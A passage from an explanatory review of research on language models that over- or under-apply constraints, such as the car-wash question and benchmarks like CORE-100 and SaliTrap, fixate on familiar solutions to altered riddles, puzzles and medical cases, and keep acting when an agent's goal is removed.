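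s = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

which is positive when the model favours walking. They placed the car wash at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres, and then did the same with a coffee shop.

For the coffee shop, s should fall as the distance grows, because people walk to a nearby café and drive to a distant one. For the car wash, "drive" is right at every distance. If the constraint determined the decision, the car wash curve would be flat and below zero. If the constraint were only one of several influences, the car wash curve would have the same shape as the coffee shop curve but lie closer to "drive".

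All seven models showed the second pattern. The correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, and the car wash curve was lower by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 units, depending on the model. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored +8.4 for a coffee shop 10 metres away and +4.9 for a car wash at the same distance. The constraint lowered the score, but the model still considered "walk" about 134 times as probable as "drive". Among the distances tested, it first favoured driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash.

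A high correlation shows that two curves have a similar shape, but one can still be steeper than the other. For Qwen3-8B, the gap between the curves was 8.8 units at 10 metres and averaged only 4.9, so the constraint flattened the curve somewhat but left it far from flat.

At 100 metres, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six phrasings of the car wash question. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving in all six, and its curve stayed below zero at every distance. However, the curve still sloped with distance, and this model had little tendency to favour walking to any destination. It scored only +0.9 for a coffee shop 10 metres away, while the other models scored between +4.6 and +26.7, so the constraint had to shift its score only slightly to produce the right answer. The result may also depend on how researchers collect the answer, because the same model said "drive" in only one of Wunderlich's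 ten runs, all of which also required a reason.

The curves also had similar shapes when the car needed petrol or a new tyre. The tyre question is a doubtful test, though, because the user has a flat tyre and the supposedly correct answer is to drive on it. Elsewhere in the study, Li and colleagues give driving on a flat tyre as an example of an infeasible action.

Two further sweeps show that a model can be right and still be sensitive to the cue. One varied the price of a cheaper shop that did not offer the service the user needed, and the other varied how far the user would have to carry a heavy purchase. Five of six models gave the right answer at every price, and four of six did at every distance. Their scores still moved with the cue, much as they did when no constraint applied, but the constraint was strong enough to outweigh the cue.

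### Testing many constraints

The car wash is a single question, so Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts to find out how common the failure is. They call this set the Heuristic Override Benchmark, or HOB. Its cues are closeness, speed, low price and names that sound relevant. Its constraints fall into five families:

- **Presence:** something has to be at the destination, such as the car at the car wash.
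- **Capability:** the proposed means can't do the job, such as carrying a sofa on foot.
- **Validity:** a precondition doesn't hold.
- **Scope:** the place doesn't offer the service.
- **Procedure:** the user has missed a step or a time window.

The 14 models were five of the seven above (all except the two smallest Qwen3 models) and nine others: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2.5 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model answered every prompt ten times.

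On the 142 basic scenarios with a constraint, the models were right 84.2% of the time on average. Presence was the hardest family, with an average of 61.5%, compared with 81.7% to 93.3% for the other four. Llama 4 Scout scored 29.4% on presence, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.1%. In 19 scenarios that came with a strong, a medium and a weak cue, average accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strong cue to 76.1% with the medium one and 84.3% with the weak one.

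HOB also contains 141 versions with the constraint removed, and 11 of the 14 models did worse on these. This suggests that some of their correct answers came from a general preference for the more cautious option. But these versions differ from the originals in too many other ways to be sure. The basic car wash scenario mentions a road trip the next day, while the gift card version mentions a friend's birthday. When Li and colleagues checked 100 of these pairs, only four met the standard they later set for a minimal change.

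### One hundred matched pairs

They therefore built a second set, CORE-100, in which the two versions of each scenario differ by a single fact. In one pair, a couch becomes a lamp, which is light enough to carry. The goal, the question and the two options stay the same. Five people judged each version, and at least four had to agree on the better action. Two others compared the versions side by side to check that only the intended fact had changed. The final set contains 100 of the 141 candidate scenarios. HOB's car wash scenario appears to have been left out because it failed validation after one rewrite.

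Ten models answered each version seven times in July 2026. The table gives their results, and its last row gives the results for the people who validated the scenarios.

| Model | pA | pR (over-activation) | Selectivity S | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
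| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, so its under-activation is 0. It also chose the constrained answer in 18.4% of the Removed cases, which gives S = 1.000 − 0.184 = 0.816 and a balanced accuracy of 1.816 / 2 = 0.908. DeepSeek R1 missed 3.6% of the constraints and over-applied them in 12.1% of the Removed cases, so S = 0.964 − 0.121 = 0.843 and its balanced accuracy is 1.843 / 2, about 0.921. On Active questions alone, Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first of the ten models and DeepSeek R1 fifth, but paired scoring puts DeepSeek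 R1 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. Their 95% confidence intervals for S overlap heavily (0.74 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.78 to 0.90 for DeepSeek R1), so we can't tell from these data which model is more selective.

The finding that Active questions overstate every model's ability is better supported. All ten models over-applied constraints more often than they missed them, and each gap was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Llama 4 Scout often made both errors. In 39 of the 100 scenarios, its usual answer was the constrained one in both versions, and in 19 it was the unconstrained one in both.

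Selectivity weights the two errors equally, but their consequences differ. Someone who drives to buy a gift card still gets the card, while someone who walks to the car wash to get their car washed has wasted the trip. An assistant that errs towards the constrained answer, driving, could therefore be more useful, although its answers depend less on the facts.

Models again missed presence constraints most often. Pooled over the ten models, pA was 0.73 for presence and at least 0.92 for every other family. GPT-5.4 chose the constrained answer in only 47% of its responses to the Active presence questions. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models said "drive" only 46% of the time on average. Over-activation was similar in all five families.

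Li and colleagues also tried stating the constraint, for example by adding that the couch is far too heavy to carry. For comparison, they added an irrelevant clause of about the same length, such as one about the colour of the fabric, and this made almost no difference. Stating the constraint raised accuracy by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B, and at most 7 for the models that rarely missed a constraint anyway. The models that benefited could evidently use the fact when it was stated but had difficulty supplying it themselves.

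The human row probably overstates how well people do, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose which scenarios to keep. Wunderlich's much larger sample, which was not selected for agreement, did far worse on the car wash question. Li and colleagues also used Claude to draft the scenarios, but this did not obviously favour the two Claude models, which came fourth and sixth.

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), a follow-up, suggests a different balance of errors for some models. It tested 14 models on 100 scenarios from HOB and subtracted accuracy on the Removed versions from accuracy on the Active ones, which equals over-activation minus under-activation. The result for GPT-OSS-120B was −0.19, meaning that its errors were mostly missed constraints, whereas the CORE-100 figures give +0.11. Switching on reasoning mode raised the result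 for Claude Opus 4.6 from +0.28 to +0.85, and none of the four models tested with reasoning on got more than 22% of the Removed versions right. That is hard to reconcile with CORE-100, where DeepSeek R1, which always reasons before it answers, got 88% of the Removed versions right. The different scenarios may explain part of the disagreement. The follow-up also reports that the constraint can be detected in the internal states of two models, even though their answers often don't reflect it.

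### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

If a test contains only Active questions, any prompt that pushes a model towards the constrained answer will look like an improvement. Li and colleagues tested three such prompts on CORE-100, each with GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1. They told the model to think step by step, to list the conditions that must hold for the goal to succeed, or to break the goal into steps or resources.

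Breaking the goal into steps raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04, the only increase among the 12 combinations that survived correction for multiple comparisons. Six of the 12 estimates were negative. Listing conditions left GPT-5.4 about as accurate as before on the Active versions but increased its over-activation by 0.05.

In a fourth prompt, Li and colleagues asked the model to imagine that the most salient resource or place was absent and to check whether its answer would still work. They analysed this prompt separately because it nearly reveals what the test measures. It lowered DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53 but barely changed its accuracy on the Active versions, so a test without Removed versions would have missed the drop.

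The instruction to list conditions had looked much better on HOB. It raised the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly all ten times from 65.8% to 74.8%, and Llama 4 Scout's from 51.2% to 57.8%. Llama 4 Scout's improvement was misleading because it came from the versions without a constraint. Its score on the basic scenarios with a constraint fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

GPT-5.4's improvement is harder to explain away because it remains when the two kinds of HOB prompt are separated, at 10.6 and 12.1 percentage points. It disappeared only on CORE-100, which also has closer pairs, a fixed choice of two answers and a different way of scoring. Li and colleagues could not attribute the disagreement to any one of these differences. They also tested only four models and one wording of each instruction, so their results don't rule out better prompts.

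### When the grader has the same problem

Many researchers use a language model to grade free-form answers, and the grader can over-apply a constraint just as the tested models do. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 responses. They already knew which option each response had chosen. In one round, the grader's instructions described the constraint from the Active version, even when the response was to the Removed version. The grader then marked 95 of 96 correct Removed answers as wrong. In the other round, it received only the question, the correct answer and the response, and graded all 480 correctly.

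An error like this would make a selective model look like one that always gives the constrained answer. The very low Removed accuracy in the follow-up by Li, Krishnan and Padman is about what the faulty instructions would produce. This doesn't show that their grader made the same mistake, but reading the chosen options directly would be a useful check.

Simpler scoring methods can fail as well. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) first scored responses to the car wash question with a program that searched for the words "walk" and "drive". Most responses mentioned both, so the program classed them as ambiguous and scored no response as correct in any condition. Jo replaced it with a program that looked for recommendations, such as "should drive".

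### An answer template, alone and in a longer prompt

Jo tested which part of a prompt would get Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer the car wash question correctly, running each version 20 times. With no added instructions, the model never recommended driving. Jo then added STAR, a template job applicants use to structure their answers, which made the model describe the situation, task, action and result in that order. With this template and a short instruction to act as an expert adviser, 17 of the 20 responses recommended driving. The adviser instruction alone had no effect.

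Jo also tried giving the model more facts instead of a template, including that the user's car was parked in the driveway at home. Only 6 of 20 responses then recommended driving. All 20 did when Jo combined the template, the facts and some further background.

The "task" line seems to explain much of the template's effect. This line was about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct responses, and about getting the person there in the three wrong ones. Once the model has written a line about moving the car, "drive" becomes a more likely conclusion. When Jo followed up by asking how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model corrected itself in 95% of the cases where it had received no added instructions, although that question strongly hints at the answer.

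Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, then tried the same template on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short prompt, the model recommended driving in all 100 runs. Jo next put the template inside the 60-plus lines of instructions for InterviewMate, an interview-coaching product. There, the model recommended driving in none of 20 responses with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

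Jo's explanation is that the longer prompt made the model answer before it reasoned. That prompt included instructions such as "Lead with specifics", and in a separate manual test one response began "Short answer: Walk." before working through the template and concluding that the user must drive. But in the condition where all 20 responses were wrong, none mentioned that the car had to be there, so the problem was not just that the reasoning came too late. The longer prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and keep most answers between 30 and 60 words. Jo did not test these features separately, so any of them could have contributed.

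The perfect score with the short prompt also calls for some caution. Jo did not test Claude Sonnet 4.6 without the template, so the newer model might have done well anyway. Neither study included a gift card version, and a template that makes a model write about moving the car could lead it to recommend driving in that version too.

### Noticing the obstacle and carrying on

Some responses mention the constraint and then ignore it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told Wunderlich that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the car wash, and then chose "walk". Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) examined this behaviour in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* using SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out as stated. For example, a user might want to carry water in a slotted spoon, refuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station or pay with a photograph of banknotes. Each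 request also includes prices, distances or schedules that invite a calculation, with six such numbers on average.

A response passed if it identified the obstacle and declined to carry out the impossible plan. Claude Opus 4.7 passed most often, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 44.5% and GPT-5.4 at 41.2%. The other eight models passed less than 30% of the time: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-R1, Doubao-Seed-2.0, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M2.7, which had the lowest rate at 8.8%.

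In many of the failures, the model had noticed the obstacle. GLM-5.1 pointed it out early and complied anyway in 44.0% of its responses, and declined in only 27.1%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 13.5% and 54.8%. Wu and colleagues also report that GLM-5.1 complied in 86.2% of the cases where it recognised the obstacle, but that percentage leaves out the responses in which it recognised the obstacle and declined, so it greatly overstates how often recognition made no difference. Some responses counted as failures because they did the calculation, even though they first warned the user about the problem.

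These percentages are a poor guide to how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected the requests to make models fail. They tried candidate requests on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept those that produced failures and rewrote those that were too easy. These four were also among the 12 models they later tested, so the selection may have made their results in particular look worse.

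Wu and colleagues then took the cases in which Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1 had noticed the obstacle but complied anyway, and asked the models about the obstacle on its own. Each model gave a satisfactory answer more than 90% of the time. The models therefore had the relevant knowledge, but something about the original request kept them from acting on it. The numbers in the request may be part of the reason, since models passed less often on requests with more numbers. But those requests may also differ in other ways, so a better test would be to remove numbers from the same request.

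Telling models to check whether a request was feasible raised the pass rate considerably. But Wu and colleagues tried this only on impossible requests, so a model that declined everything would have passed every time. They would also need to ask for something possible, such as charging an electric car at a charging station, and see whether the model still helps.

### Newer models

More recent models often get the original question right. Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all chose driving on an Opper page where several models answer it. Other models still get it wrong. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a poll of 35 models, 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving. A single answer can also be misleading. GPT-5.5, for example, recommended walking on one Opper page and driving on another.

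The question is now well known, so "drive" is even weaker evidence of deliberation than it was in February. A model that has seen the puzzle can repeat the answer, as someone might repeat "5 cents" for the bat-and-ball problem. Claude Fable 5's response explained why the car had to be there, but it also called the puzzle "a classic trick question". On another Opper page, one response cited Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini as rare examples of AI systems that had got the question right.

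One informal variant, Opper's *The car wash is 5 minutes away, on foot*, does not state that the user wants to wash a car. Three of four models still recommended taking the car. GPT-5.4 recommended walking, but added that the user would need the car if they meant to have it washed. Recommending the car may rest on a reasonable guess about why someone is going to a car wash, so this question can't show whether a model over-applies the constraint. The gift card question avoids this problem by giving the user a different reason for going. No published test of this kind appears to cover the models of autumn 2026.

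## What happens when a familiar problem is altered?

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people measured out water with three jars. In one puzzle, jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the goal is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 2 × 3 = 100. After several puzzles with the same solution, B − A − 2C, people were given jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a goal of 20. The old rule still works (49 − 23 − 2 × 3 = 20), but so does the simpler A − C (23 − 3 = 20). Most people who had practised the old rule used it again, while almost everyone who hadn't found the shorter solution. Psychologists call this fixation on a familiar method the Einstellung effect, from the German word for "attitude" or "mental set".

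Someone who uses the long rule on that puzzle still gets 20 units. A stricter test uses a puzzle that the rule can't solve. *Mind the Trap*, a later study with the same kind of task, includes jars of 14, 39 and 8 with a goal of 6. The long rule gives 39 − 14 − 2 × 8 = 9, whereas A − C gives 6. When Luchins gave schoolchildren a puzzle like this, 58% failed it under ordinary conditions, and 97% failed when the experimenters said that the test was timed and would affect their grades. In most of the altered problems that researchers give to language models, the old solution also leads to a wrong answer.

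### Training data in place of practice

A language model's training text contains many well-known problems and their solutions, though the model hasn't worked through Luchins's practice puzzles. Psychologists already recognize that people can bring a mental set with them to an experiment. *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* counts exposure to similar problems either before or during an experiment, and *Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition* distinguishes a long-term set, from expertise, from a short-term set, due to recent practice. In a model, training would produce the long-term kind and earlier messages in the conversation the short-term kind.

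Short-term habits, formed within a conversation, can be very strong. *Pigeonholing* (2026) gave models five programming problems, 50 times each, and counted how often they produced one particular solution. Claude 4.6 never produced it without first seeing it in the conversation. After five turns that included the solution, Claude repeated it in all 50 attempts on three of the problems, in 43 on the fourth and in 20 on the fifth. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed. Copying is not clearly a mistake here, since a model might reasonably assume the user wants the solution already in the conversation.

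In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) came closer to Luchins's procedure. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, which need the full calculation, and sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, which can be solved by crossing out the sevens and adding 5 and 9. If practice creates a mental set, practising on six long sums should make a model worse or slower at the short ones. When the models wrote out their reasoning, none scored lower after this practice, and all three took three steps whether or not they had practised.

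Haq and colleagues nevertheless infer a mental set because models took one step when they answered directly and three when they reasoned in writing. But written reasoning contains more steps whether or not a model has a mental set. Three of the 12 answers in the key are also wrong. For 15 + 3 + 9 = 13 + ?, for example, it gives 11 instead of 14. With written reasoning, GPT-4o scored four out of six on the short sums and five out of six on the long ones, exactly the scores a model would get under this key if it solved every sum correctly. The study therefore provides almost no evidence for or against mental sets.

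### Familiar riddles without the trick

Evidence about the long-term kind comes from altering problems that models probably met in training. In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other models on tasks they called counterfactual, such as adding in base 9 instead of base 10. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. The models did worse in the unfamiliar base. *GSM-Symbolic*, by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), found that models scored lower on school word problems when the numbers were changed, and also when irrelevant information was added. The models in these two studies are several generations old.

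Newer models still fail on some altered problems. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed. Nine models answered each version ten times. On average they got 84.9% of the originals right but 50.7% of the altered versions. The 100 people in a parallel experiment showed the reverse pattern, getting 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions right.

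The size of the drop varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 97.7% to 34.6% and GPT-5.4 from 86.0% to 43.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 96.0% to 86.0%.

To find out whether memory was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle's words and asked it to continue word for word. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is good evidence of recall, because if the altered riddles were just confusing, having memorized the originals should not have made performance worse. However, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, and only Claude Opus 4.6 did badly when the trick was removed, so a model can evidently have memorized a riddle and still detect that it has been altered.

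Fascendini and colleagues asked the models for only a one-sentence explanation and report that none used a reasoning mode. The results may therefore be weak evidence of what the same models do when they can work through a question first.

### Reasoning models and ReasoningTrap

Reasoning mode did not reliably prevent such errors in 2025 models. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, built a set of 164 altered problems called ReasoningTrap. For the mathematical part, a language model wrote five new versions of each of 220 competition and textbook-style problems, adding conditions that should change both the method and the answer. A second model filtered these 1,100 versions, and a person with mathematical training checked those that passed, leaving 84.

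The other 80 items are classic puzzles with changes that make them trivial. In one, the task is to measure three gallons, and one of the jugs holds three gallons. Another changes the rabbit problem behind the Fibonacci sequence, in which each pair keeps producing new pairs, by making the first pair permanently infertile. A reasoning model treated this as meaning "temporarily infertile" and calculated the usual growth. A third prompt included a statement that the problem was *not* the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. The model treated this as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway.

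Several models did worse on the puzzles with reasoning mode on. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 67.7% to 37.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 73.3% to 52.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 66% either way. The reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 38.4%, compared with 30.2% for the model it was built from.

Jang and colleagues give no count of how often the final answer was the old one. Instead, they measured how much of the reasoning resembled the original solution. They split each response into paragraphs, converted the paragraphs and both reference solutions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculated

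contamination ratio = paragraphs closer to the original solution / all paragraphs.

The ratio is the share of a response's paragraphs that are closer to the original solution, so a response with nine such paragraphs out of 20 has a ratio of 0.45. Accuracy changed little while the ratio stayed below about 0.4 and fell sharply above that. In wrong responses from reasoning models, the resemblance to the original solution also tended to increase as the reasoning went on. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* describes studies that show a similar pull in people, who kept starting with the wrong element when looking for a new solution to a water-jar puzzle. The ratio is a rough measure, though, because a paragraph that mentions the original solution to reject it may still count as closer to it.

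The mathematical part of ReasoningTrap also has a more basic problem, because three of the six items that Jang and colleagues print as examples are faulty. One asks for the solutions of (x² + 2x + 1) / (x² − 1) = 2 and gives the answer as 3 or −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so a model that correctly answers 3 would be marked wrong. Another gives 1/36 as the smallest possible value of an expression that can equal 1/84, and the third asks for the least value of a sum that has no least value. Six examples are too few to estimate the error rate across all 84 items, but low scores on this part are weak evidence of fixation. The puzzles are simpler and easier to check.

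### Altered medical cases

Fixation matters more in medicine, where a patient can resemble a common case and have something else. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, built 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. Each pair consists of a control case and a "trap" case. The trap case keeps most of the description but replaces the evidence that distinguishes the correct diagnosis from its closest rival, so the rival becomes correct. These are paired prompts like those for the car wash, but with a measure that looks specifically for the old answer:

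bias trap rate = pairs where the model gives the control diagnosis both times / pairs where it diagnoses the control correctly.

The denominator leaves out diseases that the model can't diagnose in the first place. A model that gets the control right can respond to the trap by repeating the old diagnosis, switching to the correct one, or giving some third diagnosis. The table shows how often six of the models did each. The last two columns follow from the accuracy figures Chen and colleagues report.

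| Model | Controls correct | Repeats old diagnosis (bias trap rate) | Switches correctly | Gives a third diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 51.9% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 60.9% | 20.5% | 18.6% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 45.0% | 66.1% | 15.9% | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 29.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 43.5% | 29.5% | 27.1% |
| Lingshu-7B | 14.9% | 36.7% | 21.4% | 41.8% |

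GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed the most controls correctly, but they repeated the old diagnosis in more than half of the corresponding traps. Stronger models were no less prone to fixation than weaker ones. Baichuan-M2-32B, a model trained for medicine, had the highest fixation rate.

Chen and colleagues go further and suggest that stronger models are more prone to giving the old diagnosis, because they learn common patterns so well that contrary evidence has less effect. The table only partly supports this. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched to the correct diagnosis about equally often. GPT-5 has a higher trap rate because its wrong answers were more often the old diagnosis and less often a third one. The rates also cover different cases, because each model's rate includes only the pairs whose control it solved, which for Lingshu-7B is about 15% of them.

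Some of the cases may support more than one diagnosis. Chen and colleagues deliberately started from cases where the correct diagnosis and its closest rival were almost equally probable, and even GPT-5 got only 54.3% of the controls right. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and accepted 96.1%, but judging whether a given diagnosis is appropriate is easier than making it unaided. A trap rate for physicians diagnosing the cases themselves would show how much of the models' difficulty comes from the cases.

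### Four explanations of a failure

A model that gives the old answer to an altered problem may be recalling that answer, but it may also have misread the change, treated it as the user's mistake, or failed because the new problem is harder. Three controls help tell these four explanations apart. One of them, retelling the problem in an unfamiliar setting, tests for both recall and difficulty.

| Explanation | Control | Result that counts against the explanation |
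|---|---|---|
| Recall of the old answer | Retell the altered problem in an unfamiliar setting | The model still fails |
| Misreading | Ask separately what the changed condition is | The model states it correctly |
| A harder problem | Retell the altered problem in an unfamiliar setting | The model now succeeds |
| A reasonable guess that the user made a mistake | State that the wording is intentional | The model still gives the old answer |

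*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) used retelling to separate recall from difficulty. One of its puzzles concerns an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to decide whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because each meeting changes the difference between any two colours by either zero or three. For one colour to take over, the other two must both reach zero, so their difference must start as a multiple of three. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4.

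Malek and colleagues altered 97 well-known puzzles to make them trivial. One puzzle asks whether a group of chameleons can all become the same color. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the answer is obviously yes, because the purple and yellow ones can pair off until all are maroon. GPT-4o solved 75.3% of the original puzzles and 19.6% of the trivial versions, while o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, solved 87.6% and 74.2%. For 64 of the puzzles, Malek and colleagues also retold the trivial version in a new setting, for example by replacing the chameleons with football fans who change their allegiance whenever they meet a rival. The table gives the percentage correct for five of the nine models on these 64 puzzles.

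| Model | Original | Trivial version | Trivial version, retold |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |

All nine models scored 5 to 19 percentage points higher when the familiar setting was removed, although the logic was the same. Recall of the familiar wording, unlike difficulty, can explain this improvement. But o1 recovered only 9 of the 27 points it had lost, so recall may not be the only cause of the drop.

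Malek and colleagues had o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash write the new settings for the trivial versions and checked the results, but they did not retell the original puzzles, which makes the comparison less certain. *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026) found that rewording a problem without changing the task can affect whether a model solves it, so some of the improvement might come from clearer wording. Retelling the original puzzles as well would show how much of the improvement comes from the wording.

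A correct answer to a chameleon doesn't rule out recall. The o1 model answered "yes" to the trivial version, but it used the remainder argument from the original and never described the simple pairing. Malek and colleagues found material carried over from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 solutions, and six of those 38 reached the right answer.

If a response never mentions the changed detail, the model may have misread the problem. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5 completely ignored the decisive evidence in more than 35% of its errors. Jang and colleagues tried to exclude misreading by having a language model judge the first 15 paragraphs of each response. On the puzzles, 96% of Qwen3-32B's responses in reasoning mode passed this check, but only 38% of those were correct. However, they asked the judge whether part of the response resembled the correct solution, which is not quite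 the same as asking whether the model had understood the condition. A more direct check is to ask the model about the condition on its own, as Wu and colleagues did with their impossible requests.

Someone who sends a slightly wrong version of a famous puzzle may have mistyped it and want the famous answer, so giving that answer can be reasonable. Jang and colleagues therefore told Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typos and that it should follow the instructions as written. Three versions of this hint raised its accuracy on the altered competition problems from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, compared with 72.8% on the originals without a hint. So suspected mistakes may explain some of the failures but probably not most of them, though the faulty items make the size of the remaining gap hard to interpret. Luchins had more success with a similar warning. When he told people "Don't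 be blind", more than half used the simplest solution on the remaining puzzles.

Nearly every question that looks like a riddle has a trick, so a model might reasonably expect one without suspecting any mistake. Fascendini and colleagues answer that this doesn't change their conclusion, because the model still hasn't checked whether this particular question needs a trick. That is fair as a description of the response, which followed the question's form and not its content, but the same tendency would usually serve the model well outside the experiment.

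None of these controls helps if the altered problem has more than one valid answer. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) rewrote a puzzle whenever a model found a valid answer they had not intended. They also restricted the possible answers to 43 of the more open-ended versions. The strongest of the 11 models they tested still solved nearly all of the 25 original puzzles but a far smaller share of the 149 altered versions.

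## Do AI agents keep acting when their goal is removed or replaced?

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a series of steps, such as clicking through an online shop, and sees the result of each step before choosing the next. Once an agent has opened a page of curtains and selected "grey", it may click "buy" simply because that is the obvious next step, whatever the user asked for. Researchers test for this by deleting or replacing the agent's goal and checking whether its next action changes.

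### How this compares with outcome devaluation

These tests are the closest counterpart in models to outcome devaluation, because both change what an action is for and leave the situation otherwise the same. But they differ in what a deliberative response would be. A rat that no longer wants its food should stop pressing the lever. An agent that can't see its goal doesn't know whether to stop, so it should ask, or do something that would help with any likely goal. An agent with a new goal should do something different, which makes replacing the goal closer to Hardwick's experiment, in which people had to give new responses to familiar stimuli.

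The training also differs, since the rat learned from the food that followed its presses, whereas language agents often learn by imitating recorded actions. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) distinguish changes described to a machine in text from changes that follow from the outcomes of its own actions. They argue that an animal experiment corresponds best to training in which an agent acts over many steps and earns a reward that depends on the result. To reproduce devaluation more closely, researchers could train an agent this way for two rewards, tell it that one is now worthless, and see whether it still works for both. They could also test an identical copy that was not told, which is impossible with rats.

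Two studies change what something is worth, but without that kind of training. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gave seven models pairs of writing tasks that differed only in what would happen if the work succeeded. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcomes compared the two pieces, to test whether the models wrote better for outcomes they valued more. The study reports a gap between the models' preferences and their behaviour. The gap isn't necessarily a sign of habit, because a model might do its best work whatever the outcome.

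The other study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested whether GPT-OSS-20B would still collect a key that had become useless. The agent moved through a maze drawn in text. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves were suboptimal, but 75% of those went towards the key. In another maze, which had two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, it collected the key in 67% of runs, compared with about 50% for an agent with no preference. The effect in the first maze was small, since the agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs. The agent hadn't practised fetching keys in these mazes, so the tendency must have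 come from earlier training or from the prompt, which explained what keys and doors were.

### Removing the task

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, removed the agent's goal. They used three simulated environments: ALFWorld, where an agent does household chores through text commands; ScienceWorld, where it carries out simple experiments; and WebShop, an online shop. They took 400 moments from recorded runs at which the agent had to choose an action, and replaced every copy of the task description with "xxxx". They kept the earlier actions, the current observation and the operating instructions the same, but left out the agent's earlier reasoning, which might have revealed the task.

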